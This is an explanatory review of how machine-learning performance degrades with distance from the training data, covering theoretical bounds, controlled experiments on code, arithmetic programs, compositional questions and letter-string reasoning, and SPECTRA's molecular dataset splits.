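*Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (Yu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the average loss on new data from the same distribution, using Lipschitz constants for both a trained network and the best possible predictor. Instead of the distance to a neighbour, the bound contains the Wasserstein distance between the embeddings of a sample and those of the whole distribution. For n sampled items, this distance shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/k), where k is roughly the number of directions in which the embeddings really vary. Halving the distance therefore takes 2^k times as many items, which is 16 times for k = 4 and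 about a million times for k = 20. The result helps to explain why models whose embeddings vary in few directions do better on average, but it does not give the error for an individual item.

### When a model can succeed far from its training data

Suppose the true law is y = 2x + 1 and the training examples are at x = 0 and x = 1, with no measurement error. A straight line through them matches the law exactly. At x = 100, the nearest training example is 99 units away, so the ceiling on the error is (2 + 2) × 99 = 396, but the actual error is 0. The ceiling is high because it adds the slopes of the model and the law, as if one were rising and the other falling.

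A linear model's error can grow with distance from the training data. If noise in the data had produced a slope of 2.05 instead of 2, with the line still correct at x = 1, the error would grow in proportion to the distance from x = 1, reaching 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 at x = 100.

Netanyahu and colleagues found a less restrictive condition under which a model can predict outside the training support. Their method describes a test input as a training example, the anchor, plus a difference. If the training inputs run from 20 to 40 and the test input is 45, the model can use 35 as the anchor and 10 as the difference. The anchor lies in the training range, and many pairs of training inputs differ by 10. Only the combination is new, so the method turns an input outside the support into an out-of-combination case.

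A model still needs some reason to handle the new combination correctly. Netanyahu and colleagues assume that the true answer is a short sum of products, in which one factor depends only on the anchor and the other only on the difference. A sine wave has this form, because for an anchor a and a difference Δ,

sin(a + Δ) = sin a · cos Δ + cos a · sin Δ

They also assume that the training pairs cover enough combinations, and that the factors vary enough for the model to tell them apart. If the model's training error is small enough, they then prove that

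test error ≤ training error × κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴)

Both errors are averages of squared differences. κ is larger when the training pairs cover the test combinations less well, M is the largest size of the true answer, and σ is small when the factors vary too little. With κ = 2, M = 1 and σ = 1, the multiplier is 4 × 65 = 260, so a training error of 0.0001 guarantees a test error of at most 0.026.

This bound doesn't include distance. It is the same for every test distribution that meets the assumptions with these constants, and it doesn't hold where the assumptions fail. With training inputs from 20 to 40, the largest difference between two inputs is 20, so the method can reach 60 by adding 20 to the anchor 40. An input of 65 is at least 25 away from every anchor, and no difference that large occurred in training. In the experiments, predictions were accurate for about one width of the training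 range beyond its edge. This method's error, plotted against distance, would stay nearly flat and then rise abruptly.

Ordinary neural networks fitted these one-dimensional functions well within the training range and failed outside it. The new method succeeded on periodic functions but was much less effective on polynomials. Netanyahu and colleagues attribute this difference to the symmetries of periodic functions, which produce the required sum of products. These symmetries are probably not the whole explanation, because polynomials can also take this form, as in (a + Δ)² = a² + 2aΔ + Δ².

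They also tested simulated robots on goals outside the region used in training. When the robot had to push an object to a goal, the average final distance from the goal was 0.020 with their method and 0.258 with both a linear model and an ordinary network. When the robot only had to reach the goal, the linear model matched their method at 0.007, so a simple model can be enough if its form suits the task.

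Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, prove a related result for models that add up separate functions of the features:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Each function can have any shape. For example, suppose a parcel's weight is the weight of its box plus the weight of its contents. A book weighs 3 kg in a small box and 7 kg in a large one, and a lamp weighs 5 kg in a small box. A lamp in a large box must weigh 7 + 5 − 3 = 9 kg, even though the training data contains no such parcel. If lamps needed extra padding in large boxes only, this sum would be wrong.

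Dong and Ma's guarantee requires each feature to have nearly the same distribution in training and testing, although the combinations of features may differ much more. It also requires that no feature be almost a linear combination of the others. Dong and Ma describe these assumptions as stylised and note that even a two-layer network has no guarantee outside the training support without assumptions about how the data change.

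The data can also determine whether a model's built-in tendencies help it. Rataj (2018), in *Distant generalization by feedforward neural networks*, trained small networks to reproduce the brightness of each pixel in a 64 × 64 image from the pixel's position. The training data for two images left out the same large region, so each missing pixel was as far from the training pixels in one image as in the other. One image contained white lines, and the networks extended them neatly across the gap. The other also contained circles, and the networks filled the gap with what looked like random marks.

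Rataj attributes the difference to the units in such a network, each of which responds identically along an infinite straight line. This helps the network continue a white line, but it also spreads the circles' influence to distant parts of the image. Support vector machines, another type of model, left fewer random marks but didn't join the lines, so they had large errors on both images.

### A bound on the average error in a new domain

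Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, ask how well a classifier trained on one distribution, the source, will do on another, the target. In their example, a company trains a spam filter on its current users' email and wants to use it for a new user. For a classifier h from a class H of possible classifiers, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

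ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ D + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

ε_T(h) is the error rate on the target and ε_S(h) the error rate on the source. The other terms are as follows.

- D is an estimate of how different the source and target inputs look to classifiers in H. For any two of these classifiers, we can count how often they disagree on source items and how often on target items. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those rates. If the pair with the largest gap disagrees on 5% of source items and 15% of target items, then D = 0.2 and the term adds 0.1.
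- The square-root term allows for the fact that D comes from samples, with m unlabelled items from each distribution. v is the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way.
- λ is the source error plus the target error of the classifier in H for which this sum is smallest. If the new user regards newsletters as spam and the current users don't, no single filter suits everyone and λ is large.

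Suppose the source error is 0.05, D is 0.2 and λ is 0.02. For linear classifiers with nine features, v = 10. With 100,000 items from each distribution and δ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 0.20. The target error is then at most 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.37. The square-root term, which allows for sampling error, makes up more than half of this limit, even with a simple classifier and a large sample.

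We can estimate the divergence D without knowing the correct answers for the target items, but λ depends on those answers. Ben-David and colleagues therefore assume that some classifier in H does well in both domains. Computing D exactly is impractical for most classes of classifier, so they approximate it by training a classifier to tell source items from target items. A low error on that task indicates a large divergence.

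Every error in this bound is an average over a distribution. Very different curves can have the same average, as with models A and B in the first section, so the bound does not determine how error varies across items.

We could divide the target items into bands by distance and apply the bound to each band, which would give a ceiling on the average error in each. But D reaches its maximum of 2 if two classifiers in H agree on every source item and disagree on every target item. Half of D is then 1, so the bound permits any error rate. A flexible class of classifiers could reach that maximum as easily for a band just outside the training data as for one much further away, and we could then no longer use D to tell which is more distant.

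### Outputs that drift towards a constant

The Lipschitz bound rises without limit, but many networks' predictions may change less than it allows. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often approach a constant as images or texts become more unlike the training data. The constant is close to the single prediction with the lowest average loss on the training set. For a classifier, that prediction is the share of each class in the training set, and for a model trained on squared error, it is the average training value.

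They tested image and text models on eight datasets, with changes such as added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by different users. To score how unusual a test set was, they trained a simple model to distinguish it from the training set, much as Ben-David and colleagues do. The score is 0.5 if the model cannot tell the two sets apart and 1 if it separates them perfectly. As the score rose, the networks' outputs generally moved closer to the constant.

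Kang and colleagues also found that unusual inputs tended to produce smaller signals in the networks' later layers, because their embeddings lined up less well with the directions that the layers had learned to use. The biases, which are fixed numbers that each layer adds to its signal, then had more influence on the output. When the researchers set the signal at a late layer to zero, the biases alone produced an output close to the constant. They support this account with proofs for a simplified type of network.

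If a model's predictions drifted all the way to a constant, the performance-distance curve would level off. Suppose a model predicts people's ages from photographs, and the ages in the test set vary around the training average with a standard deviation of 20 years. A model that always predicts the average has a root-mean-square error of 20 years, however unusual the photographs are. Netanyahu and colleagues are still right to warn that predictions outside the support of the training data can be arbitrarily poor, because they are describing what can happen rather than what usually happens.

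Outputs do not always drift towards the constant. When Kang and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool a classifier, its outputs moved further from the constant even though the images were more unusual. A model that predicts age from faces drifted towards the constant when they blurred the photographs, but away from it when they added speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for the noisier faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

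The evidence is also a limited guide to performance curves. Each score describes a whole test set, and a test set containing only one familiar kind of training item can score as unusual because it is easy to distinguish from the full training set. For the text dataset, Kang and colleagues kept only the unusual reviews that the model had misclassified, to strengthen the shift. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, so some of the apparent drift in that dataset may come from this selection.

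An output can also drift and still be correct. If a two-class classifier's probability for the correct class falls from 90% to 55%, its output has moved most of the way to an even split, but its accuracy has not changed.

### Generalisation gradients

Psychologists plotted responses against distance from a training example long before machine-learning researchers did. In an experiment published in 1956, Guttman and Kalish rewarded pigeons for pecking at a patch of 550-nanometre light, then recorded how often the birds pecked at other wavelengths. Honig and Urcuioli reviewed the 25 years of research that followed. *Olfactory Generalization in Detector Dogs* describes the usual result, called a generalisation gradient, as a bell-shaped curve that peaks at the trained stimulus.

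A generalisation gradient measures how strongly an animal responds, not whether the response is correct. A steep gradient means that the animal distinguishes the new stimulus from the old, which may be what a trainer wants, whereas a steep fall on a performance-distance curve means that the model makes more mistakes farther from its training data. A gradient can also peak at a stimulus other than the familiar one. In *Asymmetrical Generalization of Length in the Rat*, rats trained to approach a panel of one length responded more strongly to a panel twice as long.

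In *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, Shepard (1987) argued that the probability of generalising from one stimulus to another falls approximately exponentially with their distance in a "psychological space". Shepard and Kannappan explain the reasoning in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. An animal that learns one berry is edible assumes the berry belongs to some region of edible things, but doesn't know the region's position, size or shape.

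In one dimension, suppose the region has width s and is equally likely to be in any position that includes the trained stimulus. The probability that it also includes a stimulus at distance d is 1 − d/s if d is less than s, and 0 otherwise. For a width of 10 and a distance of 3, that is 70%. The animal has to average over the possible widths. If their probability density is μ²s·e^(−μs), where μ sets the typical scale, the average is exactly

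P(d) = e^(−μd)

With μ = 1, the probability is 37% at distance 1, 14% at distance 2 and 5% at distance 3. Other densities give somewhat different curves.

Shepard chose the distances in his psychological space so that generalisation falls steadily as distance grows. The fall is therefore built into the measure, and only its exponential shape is a finding. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023) extends the evidence for this shape to three sets of natural images, using judgements from 2,406 people in the United States.

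## Controlled experiments that set the distance in advance

Guttman and Kalish chose their wavelengths before their experiment with pigeons began, so they knew how far each test light was from the rewarded one. Machine-learning researchers can do the same by choosing the training items themselves, then building test items that differ from them in known ways.

Experimenters who set the distance in advance can control everything else. In data that researchers collect, an item far from the training set often differs in other ways too. A photograph of a rare bird, for example, may also be blurred because the bird was a long way off. An experimenter can instead take a training item, change one thing and keep the rest. A lower score on the new item then comes from that change, although the change may have made the item harder as well as more distant.

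### One programming problem at five distances

In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang and colleagues start from 64 problems from programming contests, which they call seeds. Each has a story, a precise format for input and output, and tests that a correct program must pass. For every seed there are test problems at five levels, and each level is meant to remove one more thing that the test problem shares with the seed:

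- D0 is the seed itself, with a solution in Python.
- D1 is the same problem, but the model must answer in C++.
- D2 has a new story, with the same input format, tests and algorithm.
- D3 is a different problem from the same broad family of algorithms.
- D4 is a recent contest problem with no deliberate link to the seed.

In one seed problem, a girl crosses a maze two cells wide while cells turn to lava and back, and the program must report after each change whether she can still reach the exit. In the D2 version, the girl becomes a maintenance trolley on two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen. In the D3 problem, the program must work out how many buses a traveller needs to get from one city to another. One language model, GPT-5.2, wrote the new stories for the D2 problems. A second, Gemini-3-Pro, checked them and solved each problem from scratch, and its solution had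 to pass the original tests.

The model was Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It learned from the seeds in three ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained it to reproduce reference solutions. Reinforcement learning had it attempt the seeds and rewarded any program that passed all the tests. In-context learning put one solved seed in the prompt, without any training. In the paired version, this was the test problem's own seed.

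A method that learns the seeds more thoroughly will probably also do better on their variants. Zhang and colleagues therefore saved the model at intervals during training and compared versions with about the same score on D0. Supervised fine-tuning took 1,900 steps to reach a score near 0.7, and reinforcement learning took 220. The table shows the share of attempts that passed every test, with eight attempts per problem.

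| | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before learning | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Paired in-context learning | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning recalled the seeds equally well, but reinforcement learning did better at every other level. By D2 the supervised model was no better than the base model. In-context learning lost almost no performance at D2, where it beat reinforcement learning by 20 points. At D3 it trailed reinforcement learning by 15 points, and at both D3 and D4 it did worse than the base model, so a solved example of a different problem hurt performance.

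The failures help to explain the difference between the two training methods. On D1, 17.6% of the supervised model's C++ programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 sort failed attempts by cause. Supervised fine-tuning reduced failures caused by choosing the wrong algorithm from 116 to 62 on the seeds, but only from 177 to 172 on the retold problems at D2, apparently because the model had learned which algorithm went with which story. Reinforcement learning reduced them to 44 on the seeds and 125 at D2.

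Supervised training doesn't always have this effect. When the researchers trained the model on its own correct solutions instead of reference solutions, it scored 0.40, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33 from D1 to D4 at the same recall. The D3 and D4 scores match those from reinforcement learning, so the losses there seem to come from copying solutions written by someone else.

Reinforcement learning's lead is also less secure at the far levels than at the near ones. With 256 seeds instead of 64, it still did better at D1 and, by a smaller margin, at D2, but the methods performed similarly at D3 and D4.

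### Measuring the gain at each level

Zhang and colleagues define three measures from the share of successful attempts r at level i:

gain(i) = r(i) after learning − r(i) of the base model

normalised gain(i) = gain(i) / [1 − r(i) of the base model]

near-far gap = average normalised gain at D1 and D2 − average normalised gain at D3 and D4

The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. At D1, reinforcement learning improved the score by 0.39 (from 0.24 to 0.63) out of a possible 0.76, a normalised gain of 51%. Its normalised gains at the other three levels are 20%, 11% and 16%. The mean is 35.5% for the two nearer levels and 13.5% for the two farther ones, so the near-far gap is 22 points.

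Supervised fine-tuning has a smaller gap, about 18 points, but it did worse at every level. Its gap is smaller because it gained less at D1 and D2. A small near-far gap can therefore mean either that learning carries over to distant problems or that it barely carries over to near ones, and readers need the gains as well as the gap to tell which.

### Whether the distant problems are just harder

The problems come from Codeforces, a contest site that rates each problem's difficulty. The average rating is 1706 for the seeds, 1736 at D2 (estimated by GPT-5), 1905 at D3 and 2076 at D4. Difficulty therefore rises with distance, so a fall in scores could be due to either.

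Subtracting the base model's score deals with part of this problem. Despite the ratings, the base model did about equally well at all levels, between 0.22 and 0.29, because Zhang and colleagues applied the same filter to D0, D3 and D4. The filter kept problems that the base model solved in less than 60% of attempts but at least once in eight. The smaller gains at D4 are therefore not simply the result of a lower starting point.

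Problems with the same starting score may still differ in how much training can improve them. A problem with a rating of 2076 might need a technique that takes longer to learn, even for a model that trains on that problem. An experiment could test this by training on the 64 problems from D4 and checking whether scores on them rise as quickly as scores on the seeds did.

Results for a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, show how much the subtraction can matter. Here the base model's scores were far from level.

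| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Reinforcement learning, recall near 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Gain | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The trained model's raw scores rise from D1 to D2 and halve from D3 to D4. Most of that pattern was present before training, and the gains from training decline gradually.

The order of the levels is also open to question. D3 and D4 are hard to tell apart by their text. The average cosine similarity between a problem's statement and its seed is 0.51 at D2, 0.37 at D3 and 0.35 at D4. In a separate test, a language model read all 64 seeds and had to pick the one that belonged to a given problem. It was right for every D2 problem and no D3 problems.

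The two training methods used all 64 seeds. A D4 problem has no link to its own seed but may resemble another one, since the D4 problems cover 23 of the 27 categories of algorithm found among the seeds. D3 and D4 may therefore be equally far from the training set under the nearest-neighbour rule. The trained models' scores are consistent with this, as they differ by only 0.02 between the two levels. With 64 problems per level, the standard error of a score of 0.34 can be as large as 0.06, so a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

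D1 and D2 may not be in order of distance either. Zhang and colleagues describe D2 as changing the story in addition to the programming language, but they mention C++ only in connection with D1. In one experiment they also told the model, in the D2 prompts, that only the problem description differed from the solved example. If the D2 answers were in Python, each level changes one thing and neither is clearly further from the seed. The second model's base score was also higher at D2 (0.16) than at D1 (0.02), which suggests that D2 is not the further of the two. It is safest to treat the spectrum as having three distances: the seed, its two variants and other problems.

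All of these distances are measured from the seeds. Qwen3-4B had already been trained on a large body of text and code, and some of the D4 problems may be close to something in that material. To control the distance from all of the training data, researchers have to train a model from scratch.

### Seven million small programs

*Beyond the Training Distribution* did this with arithmetic. The study generated every program that applies up to six operations to a single number x, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. Removing duplicates and programs without enough valid outputs left about 7 million. Given 1,000 input-output pairs from a hidden program, a model had to write a program with the same behaviour. The models were small transformers, the type of network used in current language models. Each was trained on a million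 programs and tested on 1,000 new ones.

The researchers placed every program in two spaces. The semantic space compares programs by the shape of their output over a fixed range of inputs, and the syntactic space compares them by small fragments of their structure. Both spaces represent each program as a list of 32 numbers and use Euclidean distance. The programs x + x and x × x have almost the same structure, but the output of the first forms a straight line and that of the second a parabola. The programs x and (x + x) − x always give the same output despite their different structures.

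One experiment used three training sets that differed in how often each kind of program occurred (the density) but not in which programs could occur (the support). The semantic set spread its programs evenly over behaviours, and the syntactic set spread them evenly over structures. To build these two sets, the researchers gave programs with a large mean distance to their five nearest neighbours a higher chance of selection. For the diverse set, they grouped programs that compute the same function and drew evenly from the groups. Each training set had a matching test set, and the researchers tested every model on all three test sets.

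| Training set | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Semantic | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Syntactic | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

Each score is the share of programs that a model got right at the first attempt. All the scores in a column come from the same test programs, so differences within a column can't be due to harder items. On the semantic test, changing only the training data raised the score from 13.2% to 30.5%. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between levels of the Generalization Spectrum, where the test problems change along with the distance.

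However, a closer match between training and test data didn't always help. On the syntactic test, the model trained on diverse data did slightly better than the one trained on data from the same distribution as the test.

The other experiment tested models outside the support. In each space, the researchers found the centre and drew a boundary around the 80% of programs closest to it. They trained models on programs inside the boundary, then tested them on new programs inside and outside it.

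| | Inside, 1 attempt | Outside, 1 attempt | Inside, 10 attempts | Outside, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic space | 13.1% | 13.1% | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| Syntactic space | 18.8% | 13.0% | 41.6% | 30.5% |

Unfamiliar behaviour made no difference, but unfamiliar structure reduced the first-attempt score by 5.8 points, or about 30%. Allowing ten attempts raised all the scores but widened the gap in the syntactic space to 11.1 points. Larger models didn't close the gap either. A performance-distance curve over the semantic space alone would have been flat, and a reader might have concluded that these models can handle programs of any kind.

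The test programs in this experiment differ between conditions, so those outside the syntactic boundary could simply be harder. Length does not appear to make them harder, because the models solved roughly the same share of programs at every length.

The study mostly compares one region with another and doesn't trace performance across a range of distances. The closest it comes is comparing the programs the models solved with those they failed. When the test set came from a different distribution than the training set, the solved programs were on average closer to their nearest training neighbours than the failed ones. The diverse test set showed no such difference. Two averages can't show whether success declines steadily with distance or stops abruptly at some point.

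The researchers also repeated the experiment with a stricter collection that kept only the shortest program for each behaviour. The syntactic gap grew to 56%, but this was a fall from 0.4% to 0.2%, a difference of a few programs out of 1,000. They attribute the low scores to the loss of alternative solutions, but they had also cut the training set to a tenth of its size, which may have contributed.

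### New combinations of familiar parts

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) had already traced performance over a finer scale in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, using out-of-combination questions, which combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, a model might learn from the questions "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Who produced Inception?"

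Their dataset contains 239,357 English questions, mostly about films, people and companies. The model has to translate each question into a database query. A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it used and how it combined them. Keysers and colleagues call the rules atoms and the combinations compounds. They measure how much training and test data differ with

divergence = 1 − [p₁^α q₁^(1−α) + p₂^α q₂^(1−α) + …]

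Here p₁ is the first compound's share of all compounds in the training set, q₁ is its share in the test set, and so on for the others. To calculate the divergence, we raise each compound's training share to the power α, multiply it by the test share to the power 1 − α, add up the results and subtract the total from 1. The divergence is 0 if the shares are the same in both sets and 1 if the sets have no compound in common.

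For compounds, Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.1, so whether a compound occurs in training matters far more than how often. Suppose two compounds have test shares of 10% and 90%. If their training shares are 90% and 10%, the divergence is only 0.15, but if the second compound never occurs in training, the divergence is 0.87. For atoms they use α = 0.5, which weights the training and test sets equally, and they keep the divergence below about 0.02 so that each atom is about as frequent in the test set as in training.

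They then split the dataset into training and test sets with compound divergences of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, up to about 0.7, the highest they could reach. They made at least three splits for each value and trained three types of network from scratch on each split.

| | Random split | Maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% |

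Accuracy fell as divergence rose, and divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy. *-CFQ* (2020), a later study of the same dataset, reports that the negative correlation also holds for networks designed to handle new combinations.

Keysers and colleagues also checked whether their measure was just a stand-in for complexity. The test questions in the most divergent splits were longer on average than the training questions, and models tend to do badly on inputs longer than those they learned from. But the ratio of training length to test length explained only 11% to 22% of the variation in accuracy. Complexity and distance are separate properties, because long and short questions alike can contain new combinations or only familiar ones.

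Length still has some effect of its own. When the researchers trained models on questions with short queries and tested them on questions with long ones, the compound divergence was only 0.18, but accuracy was lower than on other splits with a similar divergence.

The same divergence does not always produce the same accuracy. The three most divergent splits have divergences of 0.69, 0.71 and 0.70. The networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first, about twice their average over all three, so they must have done much worse on the other two. The splits separate different compounds, and some compounds evidently affect accuracy more than others.

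The shape of the curve also depends on the task. Keysers and colleagues repeated the experiment with SCAN, a simpler dataset in which a model translates commands such as "turn left twice and jump" into a sequence of actions. Unlike accuracy on the questions, accuracy on SCAN stayed near 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2. At the maximum divergence, it was between 1% and 6%.

### Reasoning steps and strings of letters

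Many language models now write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined whether this helps models with tasks unlike those in their training data.

They trained models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. Rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Shifting moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem has two steps, and the model has to write the string after the first step and then the final answer. In the table, R stands for rotation and S for shifting, so RS means rotating, then shifting.

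| Level | Training | Test | Exactly right | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | RR | RR | 100% | 0 |
| New combination | RR, RS, SR | SS | 0.01% | 0.13 |
| One new operation | RR | RS | 0% | 0.17 |
| Only new operations | RR | SS | 0% | 0.30 |

The edit distance measures how many letters one would have to change, add or delete to correct the model's text. It grows steadily from level to level, whereas the share of exact answers drops to almost nothing at the first change. The same outputs therefore show either a gradual or a sudden decline, depending on the performance measure.

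The result also depends on which part of the output researchers score. Rotating and then shifting APPLE gives NCCYR and then CCYRN, while shifting first gives PPLEA and then the same final answer, CCYRN. Models trained on only one order and tested on the other got every final answer right and every intermediate step wrong, probably because they kept using the order they had learned.

The new-combination test is harsher than its name suggests, because every training problem that began with a shift continued with a rotation. A model that always rotated after a shift would have made no mistakes in training, but would fail every SS problem after getting the first step right. The results matched this pattern, with the first step always correct and the final answer almost never correct. With only two operations, the training data gave the models little reason to learn that the second step could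 vary independently of the first. The 443 rules of Keysers and colleagues provide a fairer test of recombination, and the networks in that study failed more gradually.

Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical bound on the average test loss, based on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any set of items. This distance has the same weakness as Ben-David and colleagues' divergence. It is at its maximum at all three changed levels, so it can't rank them, and the bound excludes no possible value of the average loss. The researchers rank the levels with a separate measure of how much the tasks differ.

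They found similar failures when they changed the length of the strings. Models trained on strings of four letters failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to bring them back to four. Random changes to the wording of a problem also lowered performance, and changes to the letters or the names of the operations lowered it more than changes to other words.

### Larger models and natural data

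Zhao and colleagues trained models from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, and size made little difference to the pattern. They then fine-tuned two models already trained on ordinary text, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Before fine-tuning, both had given random answers to the letter problems, so the fine-tuning data were probably their only relevant training. Their performance declined in much the same way.

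The best evidence that distance caused the failures comes from changing the training data while keeping the test problems the same. When Zhao and colleagues added a small share of data on the missing task (about 0.015%), the models quickly learned to do it. The test problems hadn't changed, so their difficulty can't have been the obstacle. The same reasoning applies to another experiment, which varied the mix of one-step and two-step training problems but kept the total number constant. Training on more one-step problems improved results on one-step problems and worsened results on two-step ones.

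Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution. Their experiments support this for models whose relevant training covers one or a few combinations of two operations, but it may not apply to a model that has learned from millions of varied problems. They acknowledge that failures in natural language may be less obvious and vary more from task to task, and that they couldn't measure how far a test question is from the undisclosed training data of commercial models.

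The other measures of distance are just as hard to transfer. Keysers and colleagues could count compounds because a program had generated every question and recorded the rules it used. The semantic space for arithmetic programs relies on running each program over the same range of inputs, but a program in a general-purpose language such as Python may never finish.

The arithmetic study's models solved at most about 30% of new programs at the first attempt, while large commercial models often score above 90% on public programming benchmarks. The researchers suggest that this gap exists because a training set drawn from the whole internet contains a close neighbour of almost any benchmark problem. Their experiment can't test this explanation, because doing so would require measuring how far the benchmark problems are from the commercial models' training data.

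## Retraining the same model on splits of increasing distance

Most data come from measurements, so researchers can't generate new items at a chosen distance from the training data. They can instead split one dataset into training and test sets in several ways, with the two sets less alike each time, and train the same kind of model from scratch on each split. Keysers and colleagues did this with their film questions, using a record of the rules behind them. Biologists and chemists have no such record for their data, so they have to start from a measure of similarity.

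### How SPECTRA makes its splits

*Evaluating generalizability of artificial intelligence models for molecular datasets* (Ektefaie, Shen et al., 2024) introduced SPECTRA, a method for testing models that make predictions from DNA or protein sequences. The user first decides when two samples count as similar. For collections of different proteins, Ektefaie and colleagues count two samples as similar if their sequence identity is above 30%. Mutants of a single protein are nearly identical and would all pass that threshold, so for these they count two samples as similar if they share at least one mutation.

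The software then builds a graph, a network in which each sample is a point and a line joins every similar pair. It makes a split in four steps:

1. Put the samples in random order.
2. Keep the first sample, and delete each of its neighbours with a probability equal to the spectral parameter, a number from 0 to 1.
3. Go to the next surviving sample and do the same, until none are left to process.
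4. Divide the kept samples into 80% for training and 20% for testing.

A parameter of 0 removes no samples and gives an ordinary random split. A parameter of 1 removes every neighbour of each kept sample, so no two remaining samples are similar and the cross-split overlap (the share of test items with at least one similar training item) is zero.

Suppose there are five samples, where A is similar to B, B to C, and D to E. With a parameter of 1, whichever of D and E comes first removes the other. If B comes before A and C, it removes both, and two samples remain. If A comes before B and C, it removes only B, and three samples remain. With a parameter of 0.5, each deletion has a 50% chance of happening.

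Ektefaie and colleagues use 21 values of the parameter, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and make three random splits for each. They train and test every model on all 63 splits. They plot the score against the parameter and report the area under the curve, which equals the average score across the parameter's range.

Setting the parameter to 0.475 gave an overlap of 71% on one protein dataset and 52% on another, so the parameter is not itself a distance. The overlap isn't quite a distance either, because it is only the share of test items that have a training item within a fixed cut-off. Two test sets can both have zero overlap even if one is just past the cut-off and the other is far beyond it.

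### What the names of existing splits hide

Ektefaie and colleagues also measured the overlap in other researchers' splits. TAPE, a set of benchmark tasks for protein models, includes the task of recognising a protein's fold, or overall shape. That task's family split, which holds out groups of closely related proteins, had an overlap of 97%. Its superfamily split, which holds out wider groups, had an overlap of 71%, and the accuracy of two kinds of network fell by 50% from the family split to the superfamily split. But the fold split, which holds out even wider groups, had an overlap of 81%, so holding out a broader category doesn't guarantee a more distant test set.

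Chemists have similar trouble with scaffold splits, which keep all molecules with the same core structure on the same side of the split. *Chemical space separation* (Reimer, Do and Green, 2026) compared random splits of eight molecular datasets with scaffold splits and splits based on clusters of similar molecules. In three of the eight datasets, the test molecules in the scaffold and cluster splits were not consistently less similar to the training molecules than those in the random splits.

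This finding depends on how Reimer and colleagues measure overlap. They average the Tanimoto similarity over all pairs of a training and a test molecule, whereas Ektefaie and colleagues report a share. If a test molecule has a similarity of 0.1 to 999 training molecules and 0.9 to one other, the average is 0.1008. Removing that one molecule lowers the average only to 0.1, although the test molecule no longer has a close match in the training set. A scaffold split could therefore remove most close matches and still have almost the same average as a random split.

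### Drug resistance in tuberculosis

One of the SPECTRA datasets contains 17,474 samples of tuberculosis bacteria from patients, and the task is to predict from the bacteria's genes whether the drug rifampicin will work. Logistic regression, a simple model that gives each known mutation a weight, had an AUROC above 0.9 on the random splits but about 0.5, the level of guessing, when the parameter was 1. A convolutional network (CNN) and ESM2, a language model trained on protein sequences, stayed above 0.7.

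Logistic regression collapses because of how Ektefaie and colleagues set it up. Its inputs record which of the mutations found in the training samples are present in a new sample. With a parameter of 1, no test sample shares a mutation with any training sample, so every test input is a row of zeros. The model therefore gives every test sample the same score, and its AUROC must be 0.5. The result is still useful because it shows that the model uses no information about a mutation except its identity. Ektefaie and colleagues point out that commercial tests for rifampicin resistance also rely on common mutations, and that researchers later found these tests misclassified many patients in regions where rarer mutations are common.

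The area under the logistic regression curve was a respectable 0.86 even though the model's performance eventually fell to chance, so most of the curve must have stayed near its starting level. Because the area is an average, it can hide a late collapse, as a score on one mixed test set can. It also gives each value of the parameter the same weight, whether or not users will ever have such samples.

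Three splits were made in the same way at each parameter value, but the CNN's AUROC still varied between them, with a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.10 at values of 0.9, 0.95 and 1. Resistance to rifampicin comes mostly from mutations in one short region of a gene, and Ektefaie and colleagues suspected that some splits had training mutations at one end of this region and test mutations at the other.

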